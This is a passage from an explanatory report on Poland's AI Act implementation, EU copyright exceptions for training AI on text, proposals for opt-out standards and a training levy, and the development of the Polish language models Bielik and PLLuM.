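**Help for public bodies.** Under the AI Act, a public office must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them. A town hall that wants software to help decide who gets a benefit would have to consider, for example, whether it might treat disabled applicants unfairly. The foundations wanted the Polish AI Commission to publish guidelines for these assessments, based on the EU's questionnaires, and to answer offices' questions about them.

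The act contains no such service, though the town hall can ask for an individual legal opinion. To do so, it pays PLN 150, describes one issue and gives its own view of the law. The Polish AI Commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in complicated cases, and if it misses the deadline, the town hall's view stands. The opinion then binds the Commission in that case. This gives an office legal certainty, but mainly helps those that already understand the problem well enough to propose an answer. The Commission may also choose to publish general explanations, which could cover the same topics as the proposed guidelines.

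The minister remains responsible for best-practice recommendations and may pay research institutes to write them. The foundations had argued that the body enforcing the rules was best placed to make these recommendations and should also support voluntary codes of good practice. The Polish AI Commission got only the smaller task of publishing examples of good practice every year.

One of their technical comments was more successful. They pointed out that the draft seemed to require removing identifying details only from interpretations that somebody had requested. The act requires this for all published opinions and explanations.

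The government's general account of the consultation does little to show whose comments influenced the text. On 24 June 2025 Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji (2025) wrote to the participants that it had accepted or explained most comments. "Explained" often meant that it had declined to change the text. For example, a trade union asked for a duty on employers to tell staff how AI systems at work affect their pay and assessment. The Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji table marks this request as explained and leaves the matter for separate legislation. Most of what the two foundations wanted was easier to accept, because it concerned the make-up and tasks of a public body and would have cost employers nothing.

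The two foundations welcomed the bill, and in March 2025 the government's advisory council on charities, the Rada Działalności Pożytku Publicznego, also gave it a positive opinion in *Uchwała nr 39 Rady Działalności Pożytku Publicznego* (2025).

The foundations had particularly praised the new body's independence, which is weaker in the final act. Earlier drafts gave the body its own office, but in the final act its staff work in a unit of the digital affairs ministry. The act declares them independent when they act for the Polish AI Commission, and parliament rather than the government appoints the chair, but the minister controls the unit's budget.

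### Fears of overregulation

Business groups had a different complaint. The Polish Chamber of Commerce (Krajowa Izba Gospodarcza) criticised the October 2024 draft as a poor fit for the market in its *Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024). The chamber for IT and telecommunications (PIIT) argued in its *Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024) that the state should help AI develop and not only supervise people, and that the Polish AI Commission should support the use of AI in public procurement. By July 2025 PIIT was pleased that the ministry had accepted some of its comments, but still found that the bill did too little for innovation, according to its *Stanowisko nt Rezultatu konsultacji ustawy o systemach AI* (2025).

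IAB Polska, which represents the online advertising industry, warned that if every country published its own interpretations of the AI Act, companies would face different rules across the EU. The ministry answered that national guidance must follow EU law anyway. That is correct, but two authorities could still read the same article differently until a court or the European Commission steps in.

Employers also objected to a clause that extends the act's rules on AI systems to general-purpose AI models. In *Propozycje poprawek Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the employers' group Konfederacja Lewiatan asked parliament to delete the clause, but it stayed in. Another employers' group, Pracodawcy RP, had argued that only the EU may regulate these models. It had a good case, since the AI Act gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce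 the rules on them. The Polish act is limited to what the AI Act covers, so this division of powers should hold, but the clause makes it harder to see. For example, a Polish firm that builds a recruitment tool on an open model should deal with the Polish AI Commission, while the model's developer answers to the European Commission for its copyright policy and training summary.

In their letter, Instrat and Centrum Cyfrowe noted that people on social media were warning of an "AI militia" because the new body could work with the police. The name recalls Poland's communist-era police. Others complained that AI suppliers had no protection. The foundations advised the government to explain openly what the disputed provisions meant, how it would apply them and which ones came from the EU. Otherwise, they thought, disinformation and resentment would make the law harder to enforce.

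This was sensible advice on communication, but it didn't address the chambers' arguments about the text itself. The letter proposed no limits on inspections or extra safeguards for companies, even though inspectors' powers were a main cause of the alarm.

The final act addresses some of these fears. Inspections are normally remote, and companies can protect their correspondence with lawyers and appeal against fines in court. The police may assist only in specially justified cases, and only to keep order at the site. Inspectors still have wide powers, including access to company emails and cloud data. Anyone who obstructs them risks a fine or a non-custodial sentence.

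### The national AI policy and the new supervisor

The ministry also prepared a strategy, the "Policy for the development of artificial intelligence in Poland to 2030". UODO (2025) submitted comments on it during the public consultation in July 2025. Drabczyk's membership of the ministry's working group on AI may let Centrum Cyfrowe influence such policies, but it doesn't show what the foundation recommended on this one.

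The act on AI systems came into force in August 2026. The Sejm had two months from then to appoint the chair of the Polish AI Commission, with the Senate's consent, and the chair had three months from the same date to call the first meeting. The powers to inspect and fine took effect in late October. The Commission should therefore have been at work by mid-November, but these are legal deadlines, not evidence that it has met. It can spend up to PLN 9.3 million in 2026 and PLN 23.74 million in 2027, which has to cover inspections, legal opinions and a test environment for new AI systems.

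## What does it say about AI training data and Polish language models?

Centrum Cyfrowe argues that EU copyright law already lets researchers train AI on protected works, and that public money should support small, openly shared models in Polish and other European languages. Open Future has separately proposed how rightholders should refuse the use of their works for training and how AI companies should pay for the information they use.

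### Who may mine a text

Developers have to copy huge amounts of text to train a language model, and copying normally requires the rightholders' consent. The Copyright Directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find patterns, trends and other information. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the exceptions were meant to increase legal certainty and support research and innovation.

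Article 3 covers research organisations and heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. For scientific research, they may mine any work they can lawfully access, and rightholders can't opt out. Article 4 lets everyone else mine works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightholder has opted out. For works on the open web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable.

If a newspaper posts its articles online with a valid opt-out, a university may still copy them for a study of political language, but a start-up needs permission to train a chatbot on them. Without the opt-out, the start-up could copy them too, free of charge. It is less clear whether Article 3 still protects the university if it trains a general-purpose model and then lets companies use it.

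### The 2024 opinion on mining

The Polish culture ministry's draft copyright law of February 2024 excluded the creation of "generative AI models" from the research exception. The ministry reasoned that lawmakers had not designed the exception for AI. Centrum Cyfrowe said the exclusion was contrary to EU law and the ministry's reasoning was mistaken. It cited statements from 2019 that the text and data mining rules would help to develop AI, and a 2023 answer in which the EU commissioner Thierry Breton said the exceptions were relevant to AI developers. It also noted that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive.

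Most of this evidence concerns Article 4, while the exclusion was in the rule implementing Article 3. The foundation's better argument was that both articles share one EU definition of mining, which a member state may not narrow. The foundation also warned that the exclusion could end research on AI models in Poland, citing PLLuM, a publicly funded language model, as an example. The Act that parliament passed in July 2024 has no such exclusion.

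The foundation wanted the research exception to go further than the directive requires. Polish law let an institution use works internally, but the foundation thought it unclear whether two universities in a consortium could build a shared collection of texts for training. It proposed letting anyone doing non-commercial research, including people outside institutions, use whole works and share them so that others could check the results.

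### How to say no to a machine

An opt-out under Article 4 works only if software can interpret it. An appeal court in Hamburg has held that machines must be able to act on it in practice, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*. But website owners have no common way to state which uses they refuse.

Open Future proposed a set of standard terms in March 2025, in *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training*. Two months later a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards, adopted it as a starting draft. Paul Keller, Open Future's policy director, is one of the draft's editors.

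The group soon got stuck, as Keller (2026) describes in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*. News publishers wanted to refuse AI summaries of their articles while staying in search results. Companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that search now relies too heavily on AI to separate the two. Others feared that website owners would gain more control than copyright gives them. The group also disagreed over whether to include a single refusal covering every kind of mining. By the end of 2025 the draft had only two categories, one for training foundation models and one for traditional search, and the group had not fully agreed on either.

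Others moved faster. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, introduced its own signals for search, AI input and AI training. A group made up mostly of American publishers released Really Simple Licensing, a format that can also include payment terms. Keller worries that such schemes treat access to public web pages as something to buy, and leave out the rights of users and researchers.

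He would let different technical methods coexist as long as they share a vocabulary, so that "no training" means the same thing everywhere. The vocabulary should also make clear that legal exceptions still apply, so that a library could mine a site under Article 3 even if the site has opted out. A shared vocabulary would help developers who have to read millions of signals, but the main obstacle would remain, because the working group mostly disagreed about what the terms should cover.

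### A levy instead of licences

Opt-outs let publishers refuse to have their work used for AI training, but they don't make anyone pay for using it. *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025) proposed a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators, rightholders, public broadcasters, heritage institutions, open content platforms and publicly run AI. Keller wrote the paper for Open Future, and Centrum Cyfrowe did not co-sign it.

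His main argument is that a company should pay when it sells a service based on a model, because there is no revenue before then. When a developer copies an article for training, nobody knows what the copy will be worth. Licences for each copy would mostly benefit large rightholders that can negotiate, and would leave out people who write for Wikipedia or publish research openly.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested a temporary payment of 5 to 7 percent of generative AI companies' global revenue. In Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), Keller objected that Voss had not said whose revenue would count, or from which activities. Keller's plan is clearer about who pays, but it has no rate and no formula for sharing the money.

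The Parliament's final report, adopted on 10 March 2026, rejected a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment and repeatedly called for voluntary collective licensing. Keller replied in Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) that rightholders can already negotiate together, but that AI developers have little reason to buy licences when training on public web pages carries little legal risk.

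Polish rightholders nevertheless prefer licences to a levy. The Chamber of Press Publishers and ZAiKS, the main authors' society, want licences and payment for AI training. A levy would bring them some money, but they would have to share it with libraries and Wikipedia, and would not set the price.

The levy could also affect open models. In Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons*, Keller says research and the development of open models should be exempt, and accepts that licensing may suit music and film better. A group that trains a Polish model and gives it away would owe nothing. But a small firm that sells a customer service chatbot built on that model would apparently have to pay, because it would be deploying AI commercially. This would raise the cost of open models for the businesses their developers hope to attract, unless the levy had a threshold for small firms.

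### Two ways to build a Polish model

Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future worked together on *AI Speaks Polish*, a study of how people build Polish language models. Tarkowski of Open Future, Kuba Piwowar of Centrum Cyfrowe and Michał Owczarek, a doctoral student at SWPS University in Warsaw, published it in November 2024. They interviewed seven people who were building Polish models or training data.

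The developers complained that commercial models produced poor Polish and had little information about Poland. They wanted a model that would suggest a holiday in the Masurian lakes rather than Hawaii, give the recipe for żurek soup, and recognise that "Janusz" is both a man's name and slang for a certain type of person. They also wanted companies and public offices to be able to run a model on their own computers, without sending data abroad or depending on a foreign supplier's prices.

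*AI Speaks Polish* compares two projects, Bielik and PLLuM (Polish Large Language Model). Bielik comes from SpeakLeash, an online community that the programmer Sebastian Kondracki started in 2022 to collect Polish text. The paper describes SpeakLeash as a digital commons, a resource that a community produces and governs for shared use. A research consortium led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology developed PLLuM.

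| In November 2024 | Bielik | PLLuM |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A few volunteers, within a community of over 1,000 | Six research institutions |
| Funding | Minimal | PLN 14.5 million from the digital affairs ministry, for one year |
| Computing power | 256 Nvidia processors at Cyfronet, a public centre in Kraków | A public centre in Wrocław, with about €40 million from other grants for 300 Nvidia processors |
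| Training text | 22 billion tokens of Polish for the first version, plus some English | Research collections, open and licensed texts, web pages |
| Sample instructions and answers | Mostly translated or machine-generated | Written by hired experts as far as possible |
| Availability | Second version public under an open licence | No model public yet |

After a model has learned how the language works from ordinary text, sample instructions teach it to answer questions and hold a conversation. About half of the instructions for the first Bielik were automatic translations of English collections, and the second version relied mainly on examples generated by a model from the French company Mistral. This weakens the cultural argument a little, because Bielik learned how to answer partly from foreign material, even though it learned about Poland from Polish text. PLLuM's approach suits the aim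 better but costs more.

### Not enough open text

PLLuM's researchers found in experiments that openly licensed Polish text was not enough to train a model, which is awkward for a movement that promotes open licences. They had gathered all they could, about 8 billion words. Adding texts that publishers and public bodies had licensed to them still wasn't enough, so they also used pages from the open web. One interviewee thought even all the digital text ever written in Polish would be too little to train a model that could compete with the largest ones.

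Both projects therefore depend on the mining exceptions. SpeakLeash removed texts whose owners had objected to AI training, as Article 4 requires of a group that isn't a research organisation. It also recorded the source and licence of what it collected, which should help with the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires. Even so, one person who worked on the collection said public web data was necessary but a burden because its legal status was unclear. The developers would rather have more text from libraries, archives and publishers.

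Publishers disagreed on whether to help. PLLuM invited them to share their content in March 2024. In June the Chamber of Press Publishers replied that the offer included neither a proper licence nor adequate payment, and that publishers risked losing control of their material. It also disputed that the copyright exceptions cover generative AI. Agora, a large media group, let PLLuM use its texts free of charge later that year. Tarkowski and colleagues, who interviewed only people on the developers' side, conclude that free agreements are possible. Agora's agreement shows that this is true, but it doesn't refute the publishers' argument that they should be paid.

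### Enough computing power for a small model

To show how far Poland lags behind, the paper compares the roughly 10²⁴ operations used to train Meta's Llama 3 with a figure of 10¹⁵ that it gives for Poland's fastest supercomputer. The two can't be compared directly, because the first is a total and the second is a speed in operations per second. At that speed, the Polish machine would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to do the same training.

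A small language model needs far less. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The first Bielik had 7 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion Polish tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this takes about 11 days. The number of operations is a rough lower bound because it leaves out the English text, any repeated passes through the data, and the work Mistral had already put into the model Bielik started from. The 11 days is not the actual training time, which depended on the speed of Cyfronet's processors. Even if the true number of operations was ten times higher, it was only about a hundredth of Llama 3's and a thousandth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

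The calculation supports the finding that Polish public computing centres can train small models, but getting enough time on the machines is harder. Bielik's developers trained it during test runs of Cyfronet's new processors, and could have trained it better with more computing power. PLLuM had money for only a year. Poland's public research institutions had several hundred modern AI processors between them, while Meta expected to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of 2024.

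Some interviewees also feared that regulation would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and buy data. One gave the example of medicine, where data protection law makes it hard to get the records a useful model would need. The authors recommended more flexible rules and support for small and public-interest developers, but did not say which legal duties should change.

They used ChatGPT and two Google tools, Gemini and NotebookLM, to help analyse their research material, and hoped Polish models would soon do the job as well. The first PLLuM models became public later, in February 2025, and Bielik is now in its third generation. In a March 2026 test, both scored below the leading commercial models, though Kondracki disputes the result.

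### What the foundation asked of the EU

In February 2026 Centrum Cyfrowe and Instrat used the study as evidence in a submission on the European Commission's open source strategy. Kopeć and Drabczyk, in *European digital sovereignty requires a wide adoption of open source principles*, asked the EU to:

- make open source the default in public tenders and funding, wherever feasible;
- require AI systems used by public administrations to reveal their parameters and source code;
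- create large, high-quality text collections in European languages, free for open source projects to use;
- fund small, energy-efficient models such as Bielik and PLLuM, and partnerships between volunteers and public computing centres;
- confirm that Article 3 covers publicly funded AI training.

The rule on public administrations is the strictest because it omits the words "where feasible". A town hall that wanted a chatbot to answer residents' questions could not choose a closed commercial model, even if that model gave better answers. In return, outside experts could examine the system, and the town hall could hire another company to run it. But the proposal, like the AI Act's rules for open models, lets developers keep their training data closed.

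How much the town hall would lose depends on how good the open models are. Kopeć and Drabczyk write that small, specialised models perform comparably "in particular contexts" and produce far less carbon, but they give no measurements. The study they attached makes the more cautious claim that experts disagree about whether small models can compete with large ones. A general test can't show how well a model does one narrow job, so a sensible office would try both kinds on its own residents' questions before deciding.

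Shared text collections are easier to defend because every open project needs them. According to its *Annual report 2025* (2026), Open Future has already talked with European libraries about pooling their digitised public domain books. It also coordinates CommonsDB, a register of public domain and openly licensed works that held over 700,000 entries by early 2026. PLLuM's experience suggests that such collections will reduce the need for web text but not eliminate it.

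That makes the request on Article 3 the most important one for Polish models, and the most contentious. If the article covers all publicly funded training, a consortium like PLLuM could use a newspaper's articles against the publisher's wishes and then release a model that companies use commercially. Kopeć and Drabczyk call for a balance between researchers and rightholders, but don't explain what publishers would get in return. Their wording also might not help SpeakLeash, because its volunteers have received public support mainly as computing time.

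The European Commission is considering new copyright measures on AI. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* reports that the Commission plans to keep them separate from its review of the Copyright Directive, which it doesn't currently expect to reopen. A proposal could come in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

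COMMUNIA's contribution, *Our response to the Commission's call for evidence* (2026), draws on evidence from researchers, heritage institutions and open source AI developers. Supporters of public AI also have to defend developers' freedom to train AI on out-of-commerce works, such as old books that are no longer on sale but that libraries have put online. Article 3 probably allows this already, but one of the Commission's surveys asked whether it should be allowed. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* warns that the question could mean the Commission is thinking of taking this freedom away.
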